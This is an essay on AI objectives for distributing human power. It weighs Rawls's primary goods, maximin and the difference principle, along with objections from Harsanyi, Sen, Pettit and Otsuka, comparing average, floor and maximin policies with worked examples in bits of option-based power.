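# Power as a Rawlsian Primary Good and the Case for Guaranteeing Everyone a Minimum of Control

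## The question and the ideas it rests on

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that serves many people at once changes what each of them can do. It may divide a budget, book scarce appointments, or grant some requests and refuse others, and a decision that gives one person more options often leaves someone else with fewer. The system's designers have to decide whose power counts most, because it will weigh people somehow even if they don't specify how. They could have it raise the average person's power, do as much as possible for the person who has the least power, or set a floor that nobody may fall below and pursue some other aim above it.

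Researchers have begun to write this choice into formulas. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, describe an AI agent that tries to keep a wide range of possible goals within people's reach, without ever trying to learn which goals they actually have. They worry that automated decisions gradually disempower people, meaning that people lose the ability to achieve their goals. Since the agent deals with a whole population, its objective has to weigh one person's power against another's. The designer chooses how much extra weight the less powerful receive by setting a number called the inequality aversion, ξ (the Greek letter xi). The axioms in the paper require only that ξ be greater than zero, and how much greater it should be is an ethical question.

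The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) counted powers and prerogatives, his term for the authority attached to offices and positions of responsibility, among the goods that anyone wants whatever else they want. He also argued that people ignorant of their own place in society would protect its worst-off members. Together, the two claims seem to support building AI systems that maximize the options of the least powerful person, but whether they do depends on what Rawls meant by each.

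### Rawls's imagined choice

Rawls published his main book, *A Theory of Justice*, in 1971 and a revised edition in 1999. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, one of his chief aims was a systematic alternative to utilitarianism, the family of theories on which society should produce as much well-being as possible, in total or on average. His method revives the social contract, the idea of justifying a political order by asking whether the people living under it could have agreed to it. Rawls (1999) imagines people choosing together, once and for all, the principles by which their society will assign rights and duties and divide the benefits of cooperation, rather than agreeing to join a state or adopt a form of government. He calls this imagined situation the original position.

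The people in the original position choose behind a veil of ignorance, so they do not know what class, social status, talents, intelligence or strength they will have in the society they are choosing for. The veil also hides their values and psychological quirks, but they keep a general knowledge of economics, psychology and the other sciences. It is meant to make the choice fair, since a person who does not know whether she is rich or poor cannot press for rules that favour the rich. The meeting is hypothetical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the exercise is a way to work out where people's existing convictions about fairness lead, and it does not bind them to anything new.

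People in the original position don't know their own values, so they have no obvious basis for preferring one society to another. Rawls addresses this with primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which he assumes a rational person wants whatever else she wants. They prefer more of these goods to less. They feel no envy, so each cares how much she will have but not whether others have more.

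Rawls argues that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone an equal right to the widest set of basic liberties that all can enjoy together, including the vote, free speech, liberty of conscience, personal property and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions that everyone has a fair opportunity to reach and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The last requirement, called the difference principle, lets surgeons keep higher pay if it draws more people into surgery and leaves the poorest better off than under any other arrangement. Rawls reaches this principle by having the parties start from equal shares and then accept departures that improve everyone's position, so that those who benefit least have, "so to speak, a veto".

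Rawls puts equal liberties first, fair opportunity second and the difference principle last, and no gain under a lower-ranked principle can make up for a loss under a higher one. For example, a government may not buy poor people's votes, no matter how much richer the sale would make them. So an AI objective that only raised the lowest score would adopt the difference principle without the principles that constrain it.

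Rawls wrote his principles for the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution and main economic and social institutions, and they concern the prospects of people in typical social positions. They do not cover someone deciding how to share goods among needy people he knows, and Rawls warns that intuitions about one case may be a poor guide to the other. An AI system that handles requests from identifiable users looks more like the excluded case, though one that runs a national benefits scheme looks closer to an institution.

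### Maximin and the average

The maximin rule is a rule for choice under uncertainty: pick the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls illustrates it with three decisions whose results, in hundreds of dollars, depend on which of three circumstances turns out to hold. The first decision yields −7, 8 or 12. The second yields −8, 7 or 14, and the third 5, 6 or 8. At worst, then, the chooser loses $700, loses $800 or gains $500, and the rule tells her to take the third decision. (If the three circumstances are equally likely, the third decision also has the highest average, so the example explains how the rule works but not where it parts company with averaging.)

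The veil of ignorance connects maximin, a rule for one person's choice, to the difference principle, a standard for a whole society. Someone behind the veil might turn out to be anybody, so the worst outcome for her in any society is to be its worst-off member. If she follows maximin, she will judge each society by how that member fares. Rawls describes his two principles as the ones a person would choose if an enemy were going to assign her place in society. He denies that maximin is a sensible rule in general, and he defends its use here only because he thinks the original position has unusual features.

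John Harsanyi, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, used the same kind of imagined choice before Rawls did, in papers of 1953 and 1955, but drew a different conclusion from it. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he held that a rational chooser would assume an equal chance, 1/n, of being each of the n members of society (the equiprobability assumption) and would therefore prefer the society with the highest average utility. Utility here measures how much people's various goals matter to them.

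### Measuring power in bits

To apply either argument to an AI system, we need a quantity that the system can compute. The one considered here, though income is another candidate, is option-based power, which measures in bits how many different goals a person could attain. Heitzig and Potham define a goal as any condition that a person might want the world to satisfy, and someone who can surely attain any one of k goals has log2 k bits of power. A person with only one attainable goal has log2 1 = 0 bits, because only one thing can happen and she has no say in it. Two goals give her one bit, or one yes-or-no choice. Each further bit doubles the number of attainable goals, so four goals give two bits and 256 goals give eight.

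The logarithm lets power in unconnected parts of life add up. Someone with four options at work and eight at home has 4 × 8 = 32 combinations to choose from. That is five bits of power, two from work and three from home.

People are seldom certain to reach their goals, so the full formula scores each goal from 0 to 1 by the person's chance of reaching it, discounted for delay. It then raises each score to a power (Heitzig and Potham favour squaring), adds the results and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. Squaring gives extra weight to reliability, so eight goals that a person has an even chance of reaching soon add up to 8 × ¼ = 2, which is one bit, the same as two goals she is certain to reach.

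The measure gives every goal on the designer's list equal weight. If the list includes two brands of soap and two careers, the choice between the soaps adds as much to the sum as the choice between the careers. Rawls, by contrast, ranks liberties above opportunities and both above income.

### Three rules and four people

Suppose four people depend on an AI system for money, transport and access to services, and the system must choose one of three policies. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each person is certain to achieve whichever of her available goals she chooses.

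| Policy | Goals each person can surely attain | Power in bits | Mean (bits) | Lowest (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 256, 256, 256 | 0, 8, 8, 8 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 2, 128, 128, 128 | 1, 7, 7, 7 | 5.5 | 1 |
| C | 4, 16, 16, 16 | 2, 4, 4, 4 | 3.5 | 2 |

A designer who wants the highest average power chooses Policy A, although it leaves the first person with no choices. A designer who wants a guaranteed minimum sets a floor of power that nobody may fall below. If that floor is one bit, she must reject A, and if she also wants the highest average among the policies that meet the floor, she prefers B to C. A designer who wants the maximized minimum raises the least powerful person's power as far as possible, even if others end up with less, so she chooses C.

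Moving from A to B gives the first person one bit, her first real choice, and takes one bit from each of the other three. Moving from B to C gives her one more bit but takes three from each of the others, nine in all, leaving each of them able to reach 16 goals instead of 128. A designer who maximizes the minimum would choose C regardless of the size of that loss, even if Policy B offered the other three a million goals each.

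She does need a way to break ties. Suppose that under a Policy D the four people can attain 4, 32, 32 and 32 goals. The lowest figure is two bits, as under C, so a designer who looked only at the least powerful person would rank the two policies equally, even though the other three people do better under D. Harsanyi describes the "lexicographical" version of the difference principle that Rawls favours: when the worst-off are equally well off, compare the second-worst-off, and so on upwards. This rule ranks D above C. The least powerful person can also differ from policy to policy. It is the first person throughout the table only to make the comparison easier to follow.

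The mean is what someone behind the veil can expect if she gives herself an equal chance of being each of the four people. Under Policy A, that is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 8 = 6 bits. The same holds for any number of people, and Rawls sets out this derivation himself before arguing against its conclusion. Harsanyi averages utility, though, and a bit of power is not a unit of utility. A person might well care more about her first bit than her eighth. Measuring power in bits already gives the first person's gain a little more weight than counting goals would. Moving from A to B gives her one more goal and takes 128 from each of the others, but in bits she gains one and each of them loses one. The mean is still higher under A.

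The effect of a guaranteed minimum depends on where the floor is set. A floor of zero excludes nothing, so the designer is back with Policy A. At one bit she chooses B. At two bits only C qualifies, so guaranteeing a minimum gives the same result as maximizing the minimum. Above two bits no policy qualifies, and the system cannot carry out the designer's instruction. Rawls raised a version of this problem against the view that society should maximize average utility subject to a social minimum. He asked how anyone is to select the minimum and adjust it as circumstances change, and he suspected that people who pick a level by intuition may end up where the difference principle would have put them. Yet he also conceded that mixed views like this are much harder to argue against than utilitarianism alone. That concession matters here because Policy B applies a mixed view to power.

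### The two inferences

Two inferences lead from Rawls to Policy C. The first starts from the claim that power is a primary good. If people want power whatever else they want, and an AI system can measure it without knowing anyone's particular aims, then power seems the right thing for the system to promote, with priority to whoever has least. This inference works only if Rawls's powers and prerogatives are roughly the same sort of thing as a count of attainable goals, and if a good that Rawls wanted institutions to distribute fairly is also suitable for an AI system to maximize.

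The other inference is from the veil to maximin. On this view, people who might turn out to be anybody would judge an AI system by what it does for the least powerful person, and so would choose C. But in the table, Policy B also protects the first person from having no choices at all. A chooser behind the veil could want that protection badly without wanting other people to lose nine bits so that she can gain one more. An argument that supports B therefore does not necessarily support C.

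## What Rawls's texts count as power

The inference from primary goods to Policy C works only if Rawls meant by "power" roughly what a count of attainable goals measures. But he mostly used the word for the authority that comes with a job or public office. He took power off his list of primary goods and later put it back, and he left it out of the simplest version of the difference principle.

### The list and its revisions

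In the 1971 edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls lists the chief social primary goods as rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, and income and wealth, and he adds self-respect later in the book. He calls them social because a society's main institutions distribute them. Health, vigour, intelligence and imagination are natural primary goods, which institutions influence but don't directly control. His principles require equal liberties and fair opportunity, so the goods that can differ between people are "the powers and prerogatives of authority, and income and wealth".

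In the revised edition, Rawls lists the primary goods as rights, liberties and opportunities, and income and wealth, omitting "powers" from both passages where he gives the list. Yet he still holds that "the rights and prerogatives of authority" vary between people, along with income and wealth, and elsewhere he replaces "organizational powers" with "differences in authority". Power therefore remains in the theory but isn't listed as a separate good. Rawls made the revisions in February and March 1975 for a German translation, although the revised edition didn't come out in English until 1999. In the preface, dated 1990, he explains other changes to his account of primary goods but doesn't mention this one.

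Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, a lecture he gave at the University of Michigan, restores powers to the list of primary goods. He sorts these goods into five kinds: the basic liberties, free movement and choice of occupation, the powers and prerogatives of offices, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect (the features of institutions that give citizens a sense of their own worth). He gives a reason for including each kind. Powers and prerogatives matter because they "give scope to various self-governing and social capacities of the self". This reason has more to do with the capacities an office-holder exercises, such as judgement and responsibility, than with how much she can get done.

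Rawls reprinted the lecture in *Political Liberalism* (1993). His essay "Social Unity and Primary Goods", in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), contains the same five kinds. The last version comes from *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

| Text | Are powers on the list? | Rawls's wording for the good |
|---|---|---|
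| *A Theory of Justice*, 1971 | Yes, beside opportunities | "powers and prerogatives of authority" |
| Revised edition, written in 1975, in English 1999 | No | "rights and prerogatives of authority" |
| Michigan lecture, 1981, and *Political Liberalism*, 1993 | Yes, third of five | "powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility" |
| *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement*, 2001 | Yes, third of five | "powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of authority and responsibility" |

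Rawls also changed his reason for calling these goods primary, which matters more than the change in wording. In 1971 he described them as things that every rational person is presumed to want. In the 1990 preface he counts this account among the first edition's most serious weaknesses, because it left open whether a good is primary because of facts about human psychology or because of a moral ideal of the person. He settles on the ideal, so that primary goods are what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a complete life. Such citizens have two "moral powers", a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. These powers are abilities within people, and Rawls doesn't count them as primary goods or propose to distribute them. In the 1982 essay he adds that a survey of people's actual ends, and of the means to them, would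 not settle what belongs on the list.

This makes the first inference harder to draw. Showing that more options help with almost any goal establishes that they are useful to nearly everyone, but on Rawls's later view one must also show that citizens need them to develop and use their two moral powers. That is easy to show for a choice of occupation or religion and much harder for the two-hundredth film in a catalogue, though both add to the number of options.

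### Authority that comes with an office

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls's "powers" are the legal and other institutional abilities that go with offices and social positions, not simply a capacity to bring about outcomes or influence other people. Members of trades and professions have these powers, as do public officials. *Primary goods, social* (Mandle and Reidy 2015) describes the social primary goods in general as arising out of institutions, in the form of legal powers and immunities.

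Power in Rawls's sense is an ability that public rules give to whoever holds a position, such as a judge's ability to pass sentence, a doctor's to prescribe, or a club treasurer's to sign cheques. A burglar who can open any lock in town can bring about a great many outcomes but has no power in this sense. A judge whose courthouse is surrounded by a militia keeps her authority to pass sentence, even if nobody will carry it out. The burglar might well rank above the judge in option-based power.

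The two notions do overlap. In ordinary times a judge's rulings have effects, and a measure that modelled the courts properly would include them in her power. But it would treat institutional authority as one source of options among many, alongside money, physical strength, useful friends and luck. It would therefore combine natural goods with social ones, which Rawls keeps separate.

### What the two ideas have in common

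Primary goods and attainable options are both all-purpose means. Rawls argues that people with more primary goods can generally expect more success in carrying out their intentions, whatever those are. People who can attain more goals can expect the same almost by definition. Both ideas are neutral between goals. Rawls does not rank ways of life that respect the principles of justice, and the AI agent that Heitzig and Potham describe never tries to find out which goals people have.

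Neither idea takes account of how satisfied people are. In the essay that Sen and Williams published, Rawls imagines one person who is content with milk, bread and beans and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He would not give the second person extra income. Likewise, a person who can attain 256 goals, none of which she cares about, still has eight bits of option-based power.

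Rawls defends ignoring how satisfied people are by holding them responsible for their tastes. People with modest tastes have presumably adjusted them to the income they could reasonably expect, and it would be unfair to give them less now so that others needn't adjust theirs. But this defence requires people to know roughly what share they will get. If an AI system re-divided options every week according to who currently had the fewest, nobody would have a stable expectation to adjust to. So a designer who wants to ignore satisfaction can use Rawls's argument only if the system is predictable.

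### Positions, persons and the vote

Rawls's least advantaged are a group, unlike the least powerful person in the table of Policies A to C. In the 1971 edition, Rawls suggests defining the group either as everyone with the average income and wealth of unskilled workers or less, or as everyone with less than half the median. He says the people in the original position judge the group version from the start, rather than first agreeing to protect "literally the worst off individual" and then averaging over a group for convenience. By 1982 he had specified that the group consists of people whose prospects are lowest over a complete life, so a bad month alone does not put anyone in it.

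Judging policies by the worst-off individual can lead to a different decision than judging them by the average of the worst-off group. Suppose an AI system serves 100 people and two policies differ only in what they do for the bottom 20. Under the first, one person has no bits and the other 19 have four each, an average of 3.8. Under the second, all 20 have one bit. A designer who looks at the lowest individual picks the second policy, while one who follows Rawls and averages over the group picks the first, which leaves one person with no choices. Many people would find that hard to accept, which is a reason to protect each individual with a separate floor. But maximizing the lowest individual score departs from the difference principle.

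Rawls treats political power differently. Because the vote is one of the equal basic liberties, he does not consider whether unequal shares would make the smallest share larger. He rules out trading the vote for economic gain, and in the Michigan lecture he adds that a basic liberty may give way only to another basic liberty. An AI system that maximized the power of the least powerful person, measured in bits, would have no such rule. It would take away her vote whenever it could offer her other options that added up to more bits.

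Rawls applies three requirements to power. Political liberties must be equal, and positions of authority must be open to everyone on fair terms. Only the unequal authority that comes with those positions falls under the difference principle, as one good among several.

### The index problem

To identify the least advantaged when several goods vary, one needs an index, a single figure that combines them. Building one means deciding how much income makes up for how little authority. Rawls simplifies the task. Equal liberties and fair opportunity take priority, so the index has to weigh only authority, income and wealth. The weights have to be exact only for the least advantaged, since for everyone else it is enough to know that they are better off. Rawls proposes to find the weights by asking which combination of goods a representative member of the least advantaged group would rationally prefer.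 He admits that this relies on intuition. He also assumes that authority and income tend to go together.

Suppose the lowest-paid workers could earn $31,000 a year in firms whose owners decide everything, or $29,000 in firms whose workers elect the managers. Comparing these options requires judging whether a say in management is worth $2,000 a year, and Rawls offers no figure. In the 1982 essay, he avoids the question by using the "simplest form" of the difference principle, which compares people's income and wealth and ignores both powers and self-respect. He concedes that this form presumably can't settle the choice between private-property democracy and democratic socialism if that choice depends on the goods it leaves out.

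Power therefore plays no part in the version of the difference principle that needs no index. A designer who maximizes the lowest level of power and cites the difference principle is applying Rawls's rule to a good that Rawls had set aside.

Measuring power by options still requires weighting primary goods against each other, as Rawls's index does. A computer can add up the goals that a salary and a say in management make attainable, but the total depends on which goals the designer lists. If she lists 1,000 things that the extra $2,000 would buy and ten decisions that elected managers might take, she has set a rate of exchange between money and a say in management, probably without noticing. Rawls at least sets the weights by asking what the least advantaged would prefer.

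### Sen's objection and Rawls's reply

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected in his lecture *Equality of What* (Sen 1979; text online at The Tanner Lectures on Human Values 2024) that the same goods give different people different abilities. His example is a disabled person who gets less satisfaction from any given income than other people do. Utilitarianism would give him less income than others, and a rule that favoured whoever had the least utility would give him more. The difference principle gives him neither more nor less on account of his disability, because it looks only at his share of primary goods. Sen considers this harsh, and he extends the point well beyond disability, since people's needs also vary with their health, their climate, where they live and the work they do. He grants that if people were basically alike, an index of primary goods might be quite a good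 way to compare them.

Sen instead compares capabilities, meaning what people can actually do with the goods and services they have. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, he introduced the idea in the same lecture, and he often cites Adam Smith, who observed that a country's wealth and customs affect which goods count as necessities there. A person may need more money in a rich country than in a poor one to live without embarrassment.

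Sen's idea of capability is much closer to option-based power than anything on Rawls's list is. Suppose two neighbours have the same income, the same legal rights and jobs of the same rank, but one of them uses a wheelchair. The town has 16 places they might want to go, and only four have step-free entrances. The neighbours have equal shares of primary goods, but the one who walks has log2 16 = 4 bits of power and the other has log2 4 = 2. If the town fitted ramps to four more buildings, the second neighbour would gain one bit, while an index of income and authority would not change. An AI system that measures attainable goals would detect her disadvantage and could act on it. However, the measure weights all goals equally, whereas Sen regards some capabilities as more basic than others.

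Rawls first answered that hard cases of this kind "distract our moral perception" by making us think of distant people whose fate arouses pity. Sen replied that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. In the 1982 essay, Rawls is more accommodating. He assumes for the time being that everyone's physical and mental capacities fall within a normal range, so that he can first settle what fully cooperating citizens owe one another. He hopes to extend the theory afterwards, and says that if it can't handle even ordinary medical needs, the idea of primary goods may have to be abandoned. He suggests that Sen's basic capabilities may prove an essential complement for special medical needs.

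Rawls later answered more fully that the index measures what people can expect over a whole life, so two people with equal expectations may receive very different amounts of medical care, depending on who falls ill. He thought society should try to restore anyone who falls below the minimum capacities a cooperating citizen needs because of illness or accident. Above that minimum, he thought measuring differences in ability was unnecessary and unworkable. The difference principle still determines how much to spend on care, since spending should stop where more of it would lower the overall prospects of the least advantaged.

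Rawls's reply is reasonable for illness, but it doesn't really deal with permanent disability, which he acknowledged he had not worked out. He also comes closest here to asking what people can actually do, and he tests whether they reach a threshold. A designer who adopted that test would guarantee everyone a minimum of ability rather than raise the lowest score as high as possible.

### Power over other people

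So far power has meant the ability to act. Much of the authority Rawls has in mind is also power over other people, as when he writes about chains of command in the 1971 edition. One person can gain such power only if another loses some. For example, if a committee gives its chair two votes, every other member's vote counts for less.

If people's shares of control over a decision add up to 1, maximizing the smallest share means dividing control equally. Among n people, the smallest share can't exceed 1/n, and it reaches 1/n only if all the shares are equal. So if the difference principle applied to control alone, it could never justify giving a manager more control than the workers. Rawls can justify this because his index covers several goods, and higher wages may make up for the workers' loss of control. If a million people share control over one decision, each can be guaranteed at most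 a millionth of it, so a guaranteed minimum worth having must consist mostly of control over one's own affairs.

A count of options can miss the difference between these two sorts of power. Suppose a manager assigns three workers to morning or evening shifts. She can bring about 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rosters, which gives her three bits, and each worker has none. If the workers choose for themselves, each has one bit and the manager has none. In both cases the total is three bits, the mean across the four people is three quarters of a bit, and the lowest score is zero. Only a tie-breaking rule that also compares the second-lowest scores favours letting the workers choose. The mean and the minimum do not reflect that, under the first arrangement, one person decides when three others will be at home.

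Rawls was concerned about power at the top as well as at the bottom. In the 1990 preface, he prefers what he calls a property-owning democracy to a welfare state. A welfare state keeps everyone above a decent standard of life by redistributing income at the end of each period, but it may allow a small part of society to control the economy and, indirectly, politics. A property-owning democracy spreads productive property and education widely at the outset, so that citizens can manage their own affairs. An AI system that regularly gave more options to whoever had the fewest would resemble the welfare state, because neither maximizing the minimum nor guaranteeing one limits how much control the system's owner has over everyone else.

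### Options that someone else can withdraw

The philosopher Philip Pettit builds a theory of freedom around this kind of dependence. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in her choices at will, even if they never use it. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. The master may always do so, but the slave still needs his permission and so has reason to keep him in a good mood. Pettit doesn't think that a law restricts freedom in the same way if the people who live under it control how it is made.

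Suppose two people can each attain 256 goals. One has her options through ordinary rights, which she can enforce in court. The other has hers because an AI system grants her requests, and the company that runs it can change its settings whenever it likes. If the company is certain not to change them, both people score eight bits. The formula lowers a person's score when her chance of reaching a goal falls, so it would reflect the company's unreliability, but it can't capture her dependence on the goodwill of a reliable company, which is Pettit's case.

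A defender of the measure might ask what the second person has lost if nobody will ever withdraw her options. The question has some force. People have no need to flatter software that applies a fixed, published rule, and in that way it is more like a law than a master. Whether it stays that way depends on who can rewrite the rule and whether the people it serves can contest a refusal outside the company. Pettit's theory concerns dependence on another's will, and the relevant will here is most plausibly the operator's.

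Rawls's account leads to similar conditions for different reasons. For him, liberties and opportunities exist where the public rules of major institutions define them, so an option that a private system grants at its discretion is not yet a primary good. It could become one if law made it an entitlement. Even then, people's options might grow while authority, another of his primary goods, shrank. If an AI system takes over loan approvals and housing allocation, applicants may get more choices and quicker answers, but the officials who used to decide lose positions in which they could use their judgement. Rawls expected authority and income to go together, but they could become separated on a large scale.

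Sen's approach is more favorable to such a system because it focuses on what each person is able to do, and an AI system might help a disabled person do much more. It would still matter which abilities the system increased and whether the help continued.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit also proposes that people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Once everyone meets this standard, his theory does not require raising the lowest score any further. It therefore fits a guaranteed minimum better than a maximized one, provided that the guarantee covers who controls people's options as well as how many they have.

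## The argument from the veil of ignorance, applied to power

The inference from the veil of ignorance to Policy C assumes only that people want options, do not know how many they will have, and judge each policy by its worst result, so it does not depend on what Rawls meant by power. Rawls thought that judging by the worst result was usually a bad idea, and he listed the conditions under which it makes sense. He also came to think that the difference principle could be defended without it. Both arguments were made about a society's institutions, and they must also hold for an AI system before they can support maximizing the minimum of power.

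### When to judge by the worst result

Rawls's example of the maximin rule contains a slip. In the text, the third decision gains $500 at worst, but the table above it shows a loss. The table's figures are below, in hundreds of dollars, with each decision's worst result and its mean if the three circumstances are equally likely.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst | Mean |
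|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 | 4.3 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 | 4.3 |
| Third | −5 | 6 | 8 | −5 | 3.0 |

If the table is right, Rawls's text misstates a loss as a gain. The rule selects the third decision either way, since losing $500 is better than losing $700 or $800. But the sign affects what people give up by following the rule. The third decision has the best mean if the $500 is a gain, so nobody gives anything up by choosing it, but it has the worst mean if the $500 is a loss.

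On the printed figures, a chooser who maximised her expected payoff and thought the second and third circumstances equally likely would take the third decision only if she gave the first circumstance more than a 60 per cent chance. Someone who follows the maximin rule estimates no probabilities, but she chooses as if she thought trouble more likely than not.

Rawls therefore asks what could make such a cautious rule reasonable, and he takes three features of the situation from a 1965 book by the economist William Fellner. First, the chooser has no reliable probabilities, which gives her a good reason not to use the obvious method of multiplying each gain by its chance and adding up the results. Second, she cares very little for anything she might gain above the minimum the rule guarantees. Third, the options she rejects have outcomes she could hardly accept. Rawls thinks the features work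 best together.

Rawls finds all three in the original position. The veil hides the odds, and the parties cannot even list the societies they might end up in, so a table of payoffs understates their uncertainty. They must also choose principles that will seem reasonable to their descendants. Rawls argues that his two principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum and that the parties would not risk their equal liberties to get richer. Other principles could lead to outcomes nobody could accept. Some people have said that utilitarianism might justify slavery under certain conditions. Rawls does not rely on that example, and in *Justice as Fairness* (2001) he prefers a milder one, in which a large majority benefits from limiting the religious or political freedom of a small minority.

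In the later book, Rawls also weighs the three features differently. He gives the lack of probabilities a minor role, to avoid disputes about what probability is, and rests the argument on the satisfactory minimum and the unacceptable alternatives. The maximin rule becomes a "useful heuristic device" for getting the parties to ask which interests they could never give up.

### The same choice with an AI system

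Suppose the parties must choose an objective for a powerful AI system instead of principles for a constitution. The system will control much of their access to money, transport and services. They know the general facts about economies, institutions and software, but any of them might be an operator of the system, an official whose decisions it takes over, or a claimant who depends on it for nearly everything. They can direct it to raise average power (the objective behind Policy A), raise average power while keeping everyone above a floor (Policy B), or raise the lowest person's power as much as possible (Policy C).

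They have little basis for estimating how people would fare under each objective, so in this respect they resemble Rawls's parties, although Harsanyi would reply that a rational chooser cannot avoid using probabilities. Distrust of probabilities counts against any rule that maximizes a mean, including the part of Policy B's objective that applies above the floor, but not against the floor itself, which people can apply without probabilities.

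The danger of an unacceptable outcome rules out Policy A, which leaves one person with no choices. Whether it also rules out Policy B depends on what life is like at the floor. Hardly anyone would accept one bit of power for a whole lifetime, so the small figures in the example have to stand for much larger ones. A real floor would also have to guarantee specific things, such as food, freedom of movement, medical care and a way to contest decisions, because a count of goals doesn't distinguish these from trivial options. Once the floor is high enough that people could accept living at it, this danger gives the parties no reason to prefer Policy C.

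Rawls argues that the chooser does not gamble because she is indifferent to gains above the secured minimum. Her indifference also bears on how high that minimum should be. Let s be the amount of power at which she has enough, and let m be the highest minimum that any objective can secure.

- If s is lower than m, a floor at s already gives her enough. Maximizing the minimum would lift her from s to m, and by hypothesis she cares little about that.
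- If s is higher than m, even the best minimum leaves her short, and she has a reason to gamble on doing better.
- If s and m happen to be equal, her indifference recommends the maximized minimum, but a floor at s produces the same result.

A defender of Policy C can fairly answer that the losses of the other three also fall above s, where by the same hypothesis they matter little. Someone who has enough under both policies is therefore nearly indifferent between them, so this hypothesis gives her a strong reason to insist on enough and almost none to insist on the maximum. The choice then depends on the size of the small gains and losses, and in the move from B to C the losses are much larger.

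Rawls comes close to this point when he discusses how a utilitarian might explain the parties' caution, using a utility curve that rises steeply up to the level Rawls's two principles guarantee, bends sharply there, and is almost flat afterwards. Rawls accepts that one can draw such a curve but denies that it makes his view utilitarian, since it would represent the needs of free and equal citizens and not what people actually prefer. But the curve bends exactly at the minimum that the two principles secure, and the whole argument for maximizing that minimum depends on the bend being there. If the bend came lower, a society could satisfy the same citizens with a lower minimum.

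### The difference principle without the maximin rule

Rawls tried to prevent readers from thinking that he had derived the difference principle from a fear of the worst outcome, but many still did. In *A Theory of Justice*, he notes that economists might call the principle the maximin criterion. He avoids the name because the maximin rule is about choice under great uncertainty and the difference principle is about justice. He also worried that the name would suggest that his main argument assumed very high risk aversion. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called the rule and the criterion "two very different things" and tried to give reasons for the criterion that did not depend on the rule. By 2001 he was calling an argument from psychological aversion to uncertainty "a very weak argument", though he granted that Harsanyi and another economist, Kenneth Arrow, had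 "not unreasonably" read him that way. He explains that the parties are cautious because they act as trustees for citizens and have no right to gamble with those citizens' liberties.

Rawls now splits the argument into two comparisons. In the first, the parties choose his two principles over average utility, mainly because average utility might deprive some of them of their basic liberties. Rawls says this result gives the difference principle little support, since other principles might protect people just as well. So in the second comparison, both options include equal liberties and fair opportunity, but one adds the difference principle and the other adds average utility with a social minimum. He calls the latter option restricted utility.

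Restricted utility has the same structure as Policy B, a floor with the highest average above it. Rawls concedes that his third feature no longer applies, because both options keep people away from the worst outcomes, and he leaves probability out of the argument. He still thinks the guaranteed level under his principles is satisfactory, or nearly so, but he argues for them from reciprocity, publicity and stability. In his 1990 preface he admits that this case is "less evident" than the one for liberty and opportunity and will probably never be as strong. He adds that his theory achieves its primary aim even if the parties only prefer restricted utility to plain utilitarianism. By his own estimate, a society with equal liberties and a floor has already secured most of what matters.

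### Reciprocity and the complaints of particular people

Rawls relies most on reciprocity, the idea that those who gain more should do so on terms that those who gain less can accept. Suppose two groups are of equal size, and equal shares would give everyone $30,000 a year. A moderate inequality, which rewards people for training and effort, gives the less advantaged group $50,000 and the more advantaged group $75,000. A larger inequality gives them $40,000 and $100,000 respectively, which raises the average from $62,500 to $70,000. Rawls imagines the parties starting from equal shares and allowing a little more inequality at a time. Both groups gain at each step until they reach the moderate inequality, and after that one group can gain only if the other loses. He thinks the parties would agree to stop at the moderate inequality.

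In the draft paper *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) objects that this result depends on the order in which the parties compare the options. Each option corresponds to a tax rate, from very high for equal shares to low for the most unequal option, and the parties need not start at the highest rate and come down gradually. If they compare equal shares directly with the larger inequality, both groups gain, one by $10,000 and the other by $70,000. If they then consider the moderate inequality, it looks like a demand that the better-off give up $25,000. Either principle makes everyone better off than equality does, so reciprocity in that sense cannot choose between them. Otsuka also argues that parties who thought themselves equally likely to be anyone would choose restricted utility, which would then be the principle that benefits each of them,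 judged from behind the veil.

Otsuka still defends the difference principle, but without the veil. He asks how anyone could justify raising people who would be ahead in any case still further, at the expense of people who would be behind in any case. He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a family has one healthy child and one disabled child. If they move to the city, the healthy child's life will score 20 and the disabled child's 10. In the suburb, the scores will be 25 and 6. A parent who compares the two children's claims has a good reason to choose the city, although the suburb has the higher total. If there were only one child, with an even chance of turning out healthy or disabled, the suburb would be better for that child, with an expected score of 15.5 against 15. Otsuka objects that the veil, at least when the chooser assumes equal chances,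 treats the two children as if they were one child with an even chance of either life.

An AI system that serves identifiable people is in a position like the parent's. Under Policy B, the first person could put Otsuka's question to the other three, who would have four bits to her two even under Policy C. Her complaint is the most persuasive support for C so far, and it does not depend on uncertainty. But in Otsuka's account, a complaint's strength depends partly on how much the person stands to lose, and he grants that restricted utility might win if it made the better-off much better off and left the worst-off only slightly worse off. The other three can point out that each of them loses three bits under C so that she can gain one.

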